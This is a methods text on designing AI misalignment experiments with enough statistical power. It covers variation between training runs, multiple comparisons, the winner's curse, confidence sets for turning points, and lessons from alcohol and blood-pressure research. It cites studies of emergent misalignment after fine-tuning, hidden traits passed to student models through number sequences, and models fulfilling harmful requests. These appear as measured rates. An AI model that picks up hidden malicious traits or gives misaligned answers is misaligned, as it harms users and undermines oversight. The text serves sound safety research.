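Suppose the team in the running example trains a fresh agent for every run. At depth 4, p is 0.12 and σ is 0.04, so with 500 tasks per run the two terms are 0.0016 and 0.0002. They give the standard deviation of 4.3 points used earlier, and even 50,000 tasks per run would reduce it only to 4.0.

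For a fixed budget, the best number of tasks per run is √(r × p(1 − p)/σ²), where r is the cost of a training run divided by the cost of testing one task. Here p(1 − p)/σ² is 66, so if a run costs as much as testing 10,000 tasks, the team should test each agent on about 800.

*Projected Distillation* (2026) distinguishes training seeds, which produce different models, from evaluation seeds, which change only the answers a finished model gives. In its experiments, training seeds cause about fifty times as much variation as evaluation seeds. An error bar from repeated tests of one model therefore applies only to that model, and another model trained with the same recipe could score far outside it.

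### Settings applied only at inference

If the team takes one trained agent and varies only how finely it splits tasks, the task becomes the unit, because the same model is used at every depth of splitting. Detecting a rise from 12 to 18 percent with 80 percent power takes about 435 tasks at each depth. If the agent does the same tasks at both depths and the outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, about 220 tasks are enough.

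Researchers can also pair results by random seed. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares a new method of generating answers with majority voting on 600 math problems. With five seeds, the new method led by 3.5, 1.7, 1.7, 1.7 and 1.7 points. These differences have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. If results with the same seed were unrelated, it would be about 1.2, based on the two methods' separate standard deviations of 1.1 and 0.4.

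An experiment on one finished model supports a conclusion only about that model. A claim about language models in general requires testing several, because each model counts as one observation. Prompt wording needs repetition too. If a team writes only one set of instructions for depth 4 and another for depth 16, a clumsy sentence in the second could produce the whole rise in misbehavior. Writing several versions for each depth would show how much the wording matters.

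### The arithmetic for the running example

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when it exists. For a rise between two depths, the number of runs needed at each depth is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (V₄ + V₁₆) / (rise)²

In this formula, 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5 percent test and 0.842 to 80 percent power. V₄ and V₁₆ are the variances of a single run's measured rate at the two depths. They are 18.1 and 19.0 squared percentage points, so for a rise of 6 points n is 6.18 × 37.1/36, or about 6.4. The team therefore needs 7 runs at each depth, and would still need 6 with unlimited tasks per run.

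If the true rise is 3 points instead of 6, the team needs about four times as many runs, or 26. The team would also need 26 runs to show that a true rise of 6 points is at least 3, because that test subtracts 3 points from the rise and leaves only 3 to detect.

This table gives the power for several sample sizes under the same approximation:

| Runs at each depth | Fall of 8 points | Rise of 6 points | Both | Rise of only 3 points |
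|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 40% | 31% | 17% |
| 4 | 84% | 63% | 57% | 26% |
| 7 | 97% | 83% | 82% | 37% |
| 10 | 99% | 93% | 93% | 47% |
| 26 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 81% |

A t-test has less power than this because it also estimates the noise. With two runs at each of three depths, its power to detect the 6-point rise is about 29 percent instead of 40. If it estimates the noise separately at each depth, its power is just under 80 percent with 7 runs per depth and about 84 percent with 8.

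### Why the weaker side governs the result

A U-shape claim needs both the fall and the rise to be significant, so the joint power can't exceed the power of the weaker contrast. With 7 runs at each depth, the fall is almost certain to be significant, so the joint power is only slightly lower than the power to detect the rise. Extra runs at depth 1 would hardly help.

Joint power drops further when both differences are small. If the fall were also 6 points, each contrast would have 83 percent power with 7 runs, but the chance of detecting both would be about 73 percent. That chance would be even lower if the two contrasts did not share the runs at depth 4. When those runs happen to have low rates, both differences look larger, so the two tests tend to succeed or fail together.

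More runs are needed when misbehavior is rare. Suppose the rates are 0.12 and 0.18 percent instead of 12 and 18 percent, and the variation between runs is also a hundred times smaller. An agent tested on 500 tasks will usually misbehave once or not at all, and the team would need about 109 runs at each depth. To get back to 7 runs, it would have to test each agent on about 50,000 tasks.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tested five strengths of a KL penalty meant to keep models from misbehaving broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples, with one run at each strength. After training on bad legal advice, 23.5 percent of answers were misaligned at the weakest penalty, 0.04 percent at the second strongest and 0.17 percent at the strongest. The last two figures are what one and four bad answers out of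 2,400 would give, so they are weak evidence that misalignment rises at the strongest penalty.

Whether this is practical depends on the cost of training. Fraser and colleagues paid about $38 to fine-tune a small OpenAI model once on one of their data sets. An experiment with 24 runs (8 at each of three depths) would cost about $900 at that price, but $1.2 million at $50,000 per run.

### Simulating the whole experiment

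Simulation gives the joint power directly and can include details that the formula leaves out:

```
true_rate = {depth 1: 0.20, depth 4: 0.12, depth 16: 0.18}
successes = 0
repeat 10,000 times:
    for each depth, for each of n runs:
        r = draw from a beta distribution
            with mean true_rate[depth] and SD 0.04
        measured rate = binomial(500, r) / 500
    p_fall = one-sided t-test that depth 1 exceeds depth 4
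    p_rise = one-sided t-test that depth 16 exceeds depth 4
    if p_fall < 0.05 and p_rise < 0.05:
        successes = successes + 1
power = successes / 10,000
```

The beta distribution keeps every run's rate between 0 and 1. The t-tests should allow for unequal noise. With n = 8, the power is a little above 80 percent. The team should also simulate a plateau, for example by setting the rate at depth 16 to 0.12. This gives the false-positive rate, which should be no higher than about 5 percent.

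The simulation can also include runs that fail outright. In the Greek reasoning project, Kirouane and Petrocheilos read the one low score among their three runs as an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation between runs. If each run has a one-in-three chance of failing, a team with three runs at each setting will see no failures at a given setting 30 percent of the time. If two settings both have this failure rate, one will show no failures and the other two or three about 15 percent of the time. The team could then easily conclude that the setting with no failures prevents them.

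### How much misbehavior varies between training runs

All these figures depend on the standard deviation of 4 points between runs, and researchers have rarely measured this for misbehavior.

Fraser and colleagues come closest. They fine-tuned two small open models on ordinary instruction data, with five seeds for each combination of model and data set, and counted how many of 440 harmful requests the models fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share fulfilled ranged from 73 to 82 percent across the five seeds. That range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points, up to 2 of which could be noise from testing. Since this was the widest range they found, the typical variation was smaller.

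Repeated runs also helped Fraser and colleagues examine whether longer fine-tuning makes models more or less harmful, a question on which earlier studies had given conflicting results. With five seeds in each condition, they found that average harmfulness either rose or stayed level in all four combinations.

Other experiments show both less and more variation. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained student models on number sequences written by a teacher model with a hidden trait. With a malicious teacher, the students' rate of misaligned answers averaged 29.5 percent over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Each rate came from at most 160 answers, and sampling noise alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 3.6 points, so the training runs may hardly have differed. With a defense added during training, the average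 was 6.4 percent and the standard deviation was 5.3 points, which sampling noise can't explain.

The variation was much larger when the hidden trait was a liking for an animal. Students of a whale-loving teacher mentioned whales in 48 percent of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Each run's rate came from 10,000 answers, so almost all of the variation was between runs. A liking for whales is harmless, but the result shows how unpredictably training can pass on a hidden trait.

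At the other extreme, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that accuracy varied by only 0.3 points over three training runs, about as much as when the same model was retested. Noise can also differ between the settings of a single experiment. In a small reinforcement learning test by Kaczér and colleagues, the standard deviation of math accuracy over three seeds was 2.9 points after ordinary training and about 10 points when they pushed the model's internal activity toward an "evil" persona during training.

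The number of runs needed grows roughly with the square of this variation. For a rise from 12 to 18 percent, with 500 tasks per run:

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs needed at each depth |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 3 |
| 4 points | 7 |
| 8 points | 23 |
| 18 points | 113 |
| 30 points | about 310 |

The two Frame Colleague runs in the UK AI Security Institute experiment differed by 26 points, which would imply a standard deviation of roughly 18 points, as in the 18-point row. But two runs give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation, and three are not much better. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated a 95 percent interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for their own standard deviation of 4.4. If the coding team had estimated its 4 points from three runs, the same calculation would put the number of runs needed at each depth anywhere from 3 to about 220.

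A better pilot pools the noise estimate across settings. If the noise is similar at every depth, three runs at each of five depths would narrow the interval for a standard deviation of 4 points to about 2.8 to 7.0. The team should then plan for a standard deviation toward the upper end of that interval.

### Current practice and guidance on error bars

Published experiments usually have far fewer runs than these calculations require. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats most experiments with three seeds and reports the average. With three runs per setting, a t-test would detect the 6-point rise in the running example less than half the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of misbehavior after fine-tuning, uses one seed for each configuration and notes that its error bars exclude variation between training runs.

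Kirouane and Petrocheilos did the power calculation for their project, using a two-sided test and 90 percent power. They would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, but they lacked the resources for either.

Recent guidance on error bars mostly concerns finished models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers to each question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an ordinary comparison of two models has a standard error of about 6 points. Comparing the models question by question and averaging several answers to each question reduces it to 1 or 2 points. Wang also counts training seeds as a possible source of noise in the answers, but averaging more answers from one trained model can't remove the noise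 from its training seed.

NIST, the US standards agency, published a statistical framework in February 2026. Its announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has wider error bars because the questions are a sample from that population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses mixed models to divide the variation in scores into two components, differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The coding team could add a third component for differences between training runs.

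NIST also sought comments on a draft of best practices, which it introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalizing too far from a benchmark.

Fraser and colleagues argue that anyone claiming one mitigation is safer than another should estimate the variation between training runs, even though retraining is expensive. They also ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model would be more informative than single runs of five models. Five runs of one model are usually better for a claim about the shape of a curve, because single runs don't show whether a difference comes from the setting or from chance.

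### Ways to save runs

The easiest way to reduce the number of runs is to use the same training seeds at every depth and compare results within each seed. This helps if a seed that produces a badly behaved agent at one depth tends to do so at others. If the true rates of runs that share a seed have a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 4 runs at each depth instead of 7. A paired t-test needs about 6 rather than 4, because it estimates the noise from only a few differences. Without shared seeds, a t-test needs 8.

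Sharing seeds may not help if the setting changes training early on, because the runs then diverge. But the team risks little by trying, because even if results with the same seed are unrelated, the paired test has about 80 percent power with 8 runs at each depth, compared with 84 percent for the unpaired test. The team should choose the test in advance, since picking whichever gives the smaller p-value raises the false-positive rate.

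Using the same tasks in every run also requires no extra resources, and it removes differences in task difficulty from the comparison. But when every run involves new training, the gain is small. Even eliminating all the noise from tasks would reduce the number of runs needed by only a seventh.

Giving the weaker contrast more runs, as described earlier, helps only a little here. With 24 runs, putting 6 at depth 1 and 9 at each of the other depths raises joint power from about 86 to 88 percent under the normal approximation. The gain is larger when one side of the curve is much steeper than the other.

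A team can save much more by using smaller models, if it uses them only for exploration. A small model can show which settings break training, roughly where misbehavior starts to rise, and how noisy the runs are. But the best setting for a small model may not be the best for a larger one. Kaczér and colleagues added selected safe examples to harmful training data, in an amount equal to 5 percent of that data. When the harmful data was bad legal advice, a 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 2.4 percent of the time, compared with 13.8 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model. The gap was similar with medical and security advice, though not with insecure code. Each result comes from a single run, but chance alone is unlikely to explain three similar gaps. To make a claim about the large model, a team still has to do its final runs on that model.

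Finally, the team can check its results partway through and stop if they are already clear. This requires a stricter threshold, because testing for a rise at the 5 percent level after half the runs and again at the end gives a false alarm about 8 percent of the time. Requiring a one-sided p-value below about .030 at both checks brings the false alarm rate back to 5 percent. If the team plans 8 runs at each depth and both contrasts pass the stricter threshold after 4, it can stop. With the true rates in the running example, the team would stop early nearly half the time under the normal approximation.

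The team must fix the number and timing of the checks in advance. Adding two runs whenever the result is almost significant is also repeated checking, but without a corrected threshold. Stopping because the result looks unlikely to reach significance does not raise the false-positive rate, although it reduces power somewhat.

### What a null result permits

Suppose the team does only two runs at each depth, as in the toxic-data study discussed later, and finds no significant rise in misbehavior. A t-test would miss a true 6-point rise about 70 percent of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that misbehavior levels off. Even if the measured rates at depths 4 and 16 were identical, the team could rule out only rises of more than about 10 points.

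The team can report the measured difference with its confidence interval and state that the experiment could not detect a rise of the size that matters. The team can't claim that finer splitting is harmless or that the curve is monotone.

Ruling out a rise takes about as many runs as detecting one. If misbehavior really levels off at 12 percent, the team needs about 25 runs at each depth for an 80 percent chance of excluding a rise of 3 points. Calculating the power afterward from the measured rise adds no information beyond the p-value.

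A small sweep can still be useful to others if the team publishes the rate from every run, including the failed ones. If four teams each do two runs at each depth with the same model, training procedure and tasks, someone can combine their results to get eight runs per depth, provided that the teams published them regardless of whether they found a U-shape.

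## Confirming the result and locating the best setting

One setting in a sweep will measure lowest even if the settings make no difference. If k settings share the same true misbehavior rate and the same noise, each is equally likely to have the lowest measured rate. Two of them are the ends of the range, so the lowest rate falls at an interior setting with probability (k − 2)/k, which is 2/3 for six settings.

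The winner's curse also makes the lowest measured rate look better than it is. Suppose a team runs each of six settings twice, the true rate is 15 percent at every setting, and the standard deviation between runs is 4 points. Each setting's average then has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the lowest of the six averages is typically 1.27 standard errors, or 3.6 points, below the true rate. The team will see about 11.4 percent at the "best" setting and 15.7 percent on average at the others.

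| Equal settings in the sweep | Chance that the lowest is in the interior | Average error of the lowest rate | How often an ordinary 95% interval covers its true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 2.4 points | 93% |
| 6 | 67% | 3.6 points | 86% |
| 10 | 80% | 4.4 points | 78% |
| 20 | 90% | 5.3 points | 60% |

Running each setting eight times instead of twice would halve the average error but wouldn't change the chance of an interior minimum. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) points out that follow-up trials of a winning treatment will be systematically disappointing. An alignment team that adopts the best-looking KL penalty and then sees more misbehavior may blame a new model or new data when the difference is due to chance.

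### Explore, then confirm

The remedy is to choose the setting with one set of runs and test it with another:

1. Do a few exploratory runs at many settings.
2. Choose one middle setting and two comparison settings, one on each side of it.
3. Freeze the analysis in a preregistration.
4. Run all three settings again with new seeds and new prompts.
5. Test both contrasts on the new runs alone, and claim a U-shape only if both are significant.

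The team can make the choice in step 2 by any method, even a fitted parabola or a hunch, because the new runs are independent of it. A poor choice reduces power but doesn't raise the false-positive rate. In the running example, two exploratory runs at each of the five depths would put the lowest rate at depth 4 about 56 percent of the time, at depth 8 about 25 percent and at depth 2 about 16 percent. With eight new runs at each chosen depth, the chance of detecting the rise to depth 16 is about 87 percent if the middle setting is depth 4, 58 percent if it is depth 8, and 40 percent if it is depth 2. If exploration leaves two candidates, the team can run both and compare each end with the average of the two. With depths 4 and 8, that gives an 85 percent chance of detecting the rise but requires eight more runs.

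New prompts matter because a setting can do well by chance on particular tasks as well as on particular seeds. If depth 4 happens to suit the 500 tasks used in exploration, it will keep that advantage in every rerun on the same tasks. The final test should also exclude the exploratory runs, because pooling two of them with eight new ones would bring back a fifth of the original bias.

The team has to count a failed confirmation as a result, because repeating the confirmation until it succeeds raises the chance of finding a false U-shape. If misbehavior really levels off, that chance can reach 14 percent with three attempts.

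### When a rerun is too expensive

A team that has no budget left after eight runs at each of five depths can use four runs per depth to choose the middle depth and the other four to test it. Even if it chooses correctly, it then has only about a 57 percent chance of detecting both the fall and the rise in misbehavior.

The team can instead use all the runs and correct for having had three middle depths to choose from. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent level by three. If the team pools its noise estimate across all five depths, this correction raises the required t-value from 1.69 to 2.21. The t-values in the running example, 3.7 for the fall and 2.8 for the rise, still pass. The correction also lowers the power to detect the rise, from about 87 percent to about 75 percent.

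Another option is comparison with the best, a method Hsu developed in *Constrained Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons with the Best*. For each setting, it gives a confidence interval for the difference between that setting's rate and the lowest rate among the others. The intervals hold simultaneously, so the team doesn't have to choose a middle setting in advance. In the running example, the method excludes any depth whose average is more than about 4.8 points above the lowest. That rules out depths 1 and 16, which are 8 and 6 points above it, so the minimum must be in the interior. Depths 2 and 8 are only 3 and 2 points above it and remain candidates along with depth 4.

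Comparing every pair of depths with Tukey's method, the standard one for that purpose, would be less sensitive. Minitab's *What is Hsu's MCB?* explains that Hsu's method makes fewer comparisons and so produces tighter intervals. Tukey's method would require a difference of about 6.2 points here, so the 6-point rise would fall just short. Both methods are valid only if the team includes every setting it tried, because leaving out unpromising ones hides part of the search.

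A team may also want to know how much misbehavior to expect at the setting it picked. *Inference on Winners* develops corrected estimates and intervals for this. One version is valid for the option chosen, but its intervals can become very wide when several options are close. A second version covers all the options at once, so its intervals are wider than necessary when one option is clearly best. A hybrid of the two limits both problems. When Andrews and colleagues applied their corrections to an experiment on charitable giving, the corrected estimates for the best treatment fell below the entire conventional confidence interval.

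A Bonferroni correction is an easy way to cover all the options. With five depths, it widens the ordinary 95 percent interval for depth 4 from 12 percent plus or minus 3.1 points to plus or minus 4.1. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, offer a refinement that mostly ignores options too far behind to have won. Their interval shrinks toward the ordinary one as the winner's lead grows, and it doesn't require normally distributed or independent errors.

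These corrections affect what the team should report more than which setting it should choose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the uncorrected estimate consistently does best at minimizing regret, the loss from not picking the best option. A team that must deploy today can therefore reasonably use the setting with the lowest measured rate. But a corrected rate at that setting is no evidence that misbehavior rises on either side of it.

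### Where the minimum lies

An experiment can give strong evidence that a minimum exists without showing precisely where it is. If the curve has steep sides and a wide, nearly flat bottom, both contrasts will be significant, but the lowest measured rate could fall almost anywhere along the bottom. The breakpoint in the two-lines test doesn't solve this, because Simonsohn chose it to maximize power, as his Data Colada post explains.

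If a parabola is a reasonable model, Fieller's method gives a confidence set for its turning point, −b/(2c), by keeping every setting where the slope is not significantly different from zero. The set is unbounded when the data can't rule out a straight line (c = 0), which has no turning point. The table gives 95 percent sets for three possible results. They are calculated with depth measured in doublings and an assumed standard deviation of 4.3 points between measured rates.

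| Measured averages (%) | Runs at each depth | Depths where the turning point could be |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 15, 12, 14, 18 | 8 | 3.6 to 5.9 |
| 20, 17, 14, 11, 8 | 8 | Below 1.2 or above 13 |
| 20, 15, 12, 14, 18 | 2 | Anywhere |

In the second row, misbehavior clearly falls across the middle of the range, so any turning point must be near or beyond the ends. The third row has too few runs to locate a turning point.

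*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) notes that researchers often find unbounded confidence sets counterintuitive and use other methods. But it cites proofs that any method unable to return an unbounded set for a ratio can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. Reporting Fieller's set only when it is finite doesn't help either, because under some conditions the coverage of the finite sets alone can be as low as zero (Tsao, 1998). A team that gets an unbounded set should report it, since it means the data don't locate a turning point.

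The delta method always returns a finite, symmetric interval. Lye and Hirschberg's *Ratios of Parameters* compares it with the Fieller method on data about national income and sulfur dioxide pollution, where pollution is supposed to rise with income and then fall. The estimated peak is at about $12,800 per person. The delta interval, $9,400 to $16,200, lies within the observed incomes, which reach $18,100. The Fieller interval runs from $10,000 to $26,700, so pollution may not start to fall anywhere in the observed range. The methods agree when the curvature is precisely estimated. Yu and Reiser's *A Test for Comparing the Location of Quadratic Growth Curves* reports simulations with a sharply curved parabola, in which nominal 95 percent intervals from both methods covered the true turning point between 93 and 95 percent of the time.

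Neither method protects against fitting the wrong curve. Plassmann and Khanna (2007) warn in *Assessing the Precision of Turning Point Estimates in Polynomial Regression Functions* that an interval for the turning point is invalid if the true relationship has no turning point.

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, and it can find the setting with the least misbehavior without assuming a curve. Suppose the coding team has eight runs at each depth, with averages of 20, 15, 12, 14 and 18 percent. For each depth, it draws eight of those runs at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It records which depth has the lowest average and repeats the process 10,000 times. Depth 4 will be lowest in about 80 percent of the resamples, depth 8 in 15 percent and depth 2 in 5 percent.

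The team could also fit a parabola to each resample, again in doublings. About 95 percent of the turning points would then fall between depths 3.7 and 5.7. This range is much narrower because the steep outer parts of the curve help locate the bottom, but they help only if the curve is close to a parabola. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) makes a weaker assumption by refitting a flexible curve to each bootstrap sample. It puts the low point of the Toronto ethane series at the end of October 2008, with a 95 percent interval from October 2007 to July 2009.

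Some depth will show the least misbehavior in every resample, so this bootstrap would locate a minimum even if the true curve were flat. The team should therefore use it only after both contrasts are significant. It also needs more than a few runs at each depth, because with only two, resampling understates the standard error by about 30 percent. The bootstrap is also unreliable for estimating how low the minimum is. In simulations in *Local optimization-based statistical inference* (2015), ordinary bootstrap intervals for the lowest value of an unknown curve had poor coverage.

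**Flat bottoms.** *Estimation and inference for minimizer and minimum of convex functions* (Cai, Chen and Zhu, 2023) proves a limit on how well both the location and the height of a convex curve's minimum can be estimated. The error in the location times the square of the error in the height can't fall below a constant multiple of the noise variance. A flatter bottom makes the height easier to estimate but the location harder.

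Their formulas also imply that, when the exact form of the curve is unknown, halving the error in the location of the minimum takes about 8 times as much data if the curve is V-shaped at the bottom, 32 times as much if it is rounded like a parabola, and 512 times as much if it is as flat as a fourth power. Few alignment teams could collect even 8 times as much data, so it usually makes more sense to report a range.

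For the running example, a reasonable range is depths 2 to 8, the ones that Hsu's method couldn't exclude. Any of these depths might be the best, but they may not all be nearly as good as the best. The measured rate at depth 8 is 2 points above the rate at depth 4, but the one-sided 95 percent upper limit on the true difference is 5.8 points. If a team wants to tell others that any depth from 2 to 8 is safe to use, it needs enough runs to exclude a difference that would matter.

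### Whether the best setting moves

A confirmed minimum applies to the model, tasks and training length in the experiment. To find out whether it holds elsewhere, the team has to repeat both contrasts under new conditions. It also has to compare the locations directly, because finding the lowest rate at depth 4 in one model and depth 8 in another could easily be chance. Suppose eight runs at each depth give these averages:

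| Misbehavior (%) | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 | Depth 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| Large model | 24 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 14 |

Going from depth 4 to depth 8 adds 2 points of misbehavior in the small model and removes 3 in the large one. These changes differ by 5 points, with a standard error of 3.0. That gives a t-value of 1.6, which isn't quite significant even in a one-sided test. The team would need about 19 runs at each of these depths in each model for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

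Fitted parabolas make the shift look clearer, because the Fieller intervals for the two models' turning points don't overlap. The small model's interval is 3.6 to 5.9, as before, and the large model's starts at about 6.1. But the large model's interval extends past depth 180, and the model's measured rise from depth 8 to depth 16 has a t-value of only 0.9. If the parabolas are right, the turning point has moved, but it may now be outside the tested range. Yu and Reiser give a formal test for a shift in the turning point, but it uses the delta method, which would be unreliable for a curve as poorly determined as the large model's.

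The same check applies to training length. If a stronger KL penalty mainly delays misbehavior, the best penalty after 500 steps may be too weak after 1,500. A team that can't run a full sweep under each new condition can test just the original middle setting and its two comparison settings. These runs would show whether the old recommendation still holds, but not where the new minimum is.

A theory that predicts how the minimum moves makes these checks much more informative. In the earlier formula, 16/d + c·d, c is the harm from each extra subtask. If the harm comes from missing context, showing each agent more of the program should reduce c, and a reduction from 1 to 0.25 should move the minimum from depth 4 to depth 8. If the harm comes from something extra context doesn't affect, such as the number of model calls, the minimum should stay where it was. The experiment could therefore count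 against either explanation. The theory also predicts the best setting before any runs under the new condition, so the team doesn't have to search for it and then correct for the search. HedgeTune, a method discussed later, uses a theory of this kind to choose how hard to optimize an imperfect reward.

### What to report

A report of an optimal range should contain:

- every setting the team tried, with the misbehavior rate from each run, including failed runs;
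- which runs were exploratory and which were confirmatory, and when the team froze the analysis;
- the measured fall and rise, each with a confidence interval;
- the misbehavior rate at the recommended setting, from fresh runs or corrected for selection;
- the range of settings that could be best, the method that produced it, and whether it is unbounded or reaches the end of the tested range;
- how much worse the settings in that range could be than the best one;
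- the models, tasks and training lengths on which the team repeated the test, including those where it failed;
- whether the optimum is a minimum of misbehavior itself or a trade-off, and if it is a trade-off, the weight given to each outcome.

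## What happened to such claims in medicine and toxicology

Medical researchers have claimed for decades that a middle amount of something is best, and later studies tested several of these claims on samples far larger than any alignment team will have. In most of the cases below, the later studies confirmed only one side of the curve.

### Alcohol and the people who don't drink

The best-known claim is that moderate drinkers live longest. Researchers ask a large group of people how much they drink, then count deaths over the following years. The death rate is usually lowest among light drinkers, somewhat higher among nondrinkers and highest among heavy drinkers. A graph of death rate against alcohol intake therefore forms a lopsided U, known as a J-curve.

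Its left side is the doubtful one. Many studies counted former drinkers as abstainers, and people often quit drinking because they are ill. *Association Between Daily Alcohol Intake and Risk of All-Cause Mortality* (Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues, 2023) combined 107 studies of 4.8 million people. Only 21 of the studies excluded both former and occasional drinkers from the comparison group. The table gives the risk of death relative to abstainers, with 95 percent intervals, before and after adjusting for this bias and other differences between studies.

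| Alcohol per day | Unadjusted | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 to 24 g (up to about two drinks) | 0.85 (0.81–0.88) | 0.93 (0.85–1.01) |
| 25 to 44 g | 1.02 (0.96–1.08) | 1.05 (0.96–1.14) |
| 45 to 64 g | 1.07 (0.99–1.16) | 1.19 (1.07–1.32) |
| 65 g or more | 1.35 (1.26–1.46) | 1.35 (1.23–1.47) |

In the unadjusted column, both the fall and the rise are highly significant. A test such as the two-lines test looks for a significant fall and a significant rise, so it can't detect that the groups differ in other ways.

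Adjustment halves the apparent benefit of light drinking, but the harm of heavy drinking remains. Zhao and colleagues conclude that light drinking was not associated with protection. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the adjusted interval runs from a 15 percent reduction in risk to a 1 percent increase.

Former drinkers probably don't explain the whole dip. Their risk of death was 26 percent higher than that of lifetime abstainers. Even if they made up half of a study's "abstainers", that group's risk would be only 13 percent higher than that of lifetime abstainers, and light drinkers who gained nothing from alcohol would appear to have a risk about 12 percent lower than the group's. Light drinkers also tend to have better diets, healthier teeth and higher incomes than abstainers, and alcohol is unlikely to have caused these differences.

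In *Alcohol intake and cause-specific mortality*, a study of 512,000 adults in China, men's death rates followed a J- or U-shaped curve when nondrinkers were included. Among current drinkers alone, the rate rose by 18 percent for every 100 grams of alcohol a week. However, *Impact of Alcohol Consumption on Cardiovascular Events* describes a large cohort study that kept former and occasional drinkers out of the nondrinking group and still found a J-curve.

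A long randomized trial could settle whether moderate drinking is protective, but the one led by the US National Institutes of Health ended early. Researchers have turned to Mendelian randomization, which compares people with different inherited variants that influence how much they drink. People inherit these variants at random, so the comparison resembles a trial. Biddinger, Emdin and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Habitual Alcohol Intake With Risk of Cardiovascular Disease*, studied 371,463 people in Britain. Risk followed the usual J-curve when plotted against reported drinking, but the lower risk of high blood pressure and coronary disease among moderate drinkers was no longer significant after adjustment for six lifestyle factors. In the genetic analysis, risk rose at every level of drinking, slowly at first. Kassaw, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Alcohol consumption and the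 risk of all-cause and cause-specific mortality*, estimated that each extra 8 grams of alcohol a day raises the odds of death by 27 percent, and found no sign of a curve.

This is good evidence that more drinking does harm on average. It is weaker evidence about light drinking, because the average effect would also be harmful if one drink a day helped slightly and four did serious damage. The genetic methods for finding the shape of the curve also have problems, described below.

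Two reviews prepared for the US dietary guidelines came to different conclusions. The National Academies' *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025) concluded with moderate certainty that moderate drinkers have a lower death rate than people who never drank, by 16 percent according to Advisory Board (2025). This comparison keeps former drinkers out of the non-drinking group, but it doesn't remove differences in health and income between the two groups.

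The other review, *Scientific Findings of the Alcohol Intake & Health Study* (first released as a draft by Shield, Keyes and colleagues, 2025), estimated alcohol's effect on each disease and applied the results to US death records. The version published in June 2026 found no net protection at any level of drinking, according to The ASCO Post (2026). It estimated the lifetime risk of dying from alcohol at 1 in 1,000 for people who have more than 7 drinks a week, 1 in 100 above 8.5 drinks and 1 in 25 at 14. These figures fit a risk that is near zero at 7 drinks and then rises steadily, by about 0.6 percentage points for each extra weekly drink. The risk grows tenfold between 7 and 8.5 drinks because it starts so low.

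The reviews agree that heavy drinking raises risk but disagree about whether light drinking lowers it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some of the National Academies panelists had financial ties to the alcohol industry, and that the industry called the other study ideologically driven. The guidelines issued in January 2026 advise Americans to drink less but give no daily limit. Confounding at low levels of drinking probably accounts for most of the dip in the J-curve, though a small benefit from light drinking remains possible.

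### Blood pressure, where researchers could run the trials

Doctors have long worried that lowering blood pressure too far does harm, and patient data seemed to confirm it. Vidal-Petiot and colleagues followed 22,672 people with coronary disease who were being treated for high blood pressure (*Cardiovascular Event Rates and Mortality According to Achieved Systolic and Diastolic Blood Pressure*, 2016). Those with a systolic pressure (the upper number) below 120 had a 56 percent higher rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths than those between 120 and 129. However, a failing heart can also lower blood pressure, so existing illness may explain some of the difference.

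*A Randomized Trial of Intensive versus Standard Blood-Pressure Control* (SPRINT Research Group, 2015) randomly assigned 9,361 people at high cardiovascular risk to a systolic target below 120 or below 140 mm Hg. The lower target cut the rate of cardiovascular events by 25 percent (confidence interval 11 to 36 percent) and the rate of death by 27 percent.

*Influence of Baseline Diastolic Blood Pressure on Effects of Intensive Compared With Standard Blood Pressure Control* (Beddhu et al., 2018) is a later analysis of SPRINT that grouped participants by their diastolic pressure at the start of the trial. The event rate was U-shaped, with more cardiovascular events among people with very low or very high diastolic pressure than among those in between. If low diastolic pressure had caused the extra events, lowering it further should have harmed the people who started lowest. Instead, the intensive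 target reduced the event rate by 22 percent in the lowest fifth and by 26 percent in everyone else. Because the lowest fifth included so few people, the confidence interval for their result extends to a 7 percent increase.

An earlier trial, ACCORD, compared the same two targets in 4,733 people with diabetes and found a 12 percent reduction that was not statistically significant. BPROAD, published in late 2024, repeated the comparison in 12,821 people with diabetes and found a significant reduction of 21 percent. ACCORD therefore probably had too little statistical power to detect the effect.

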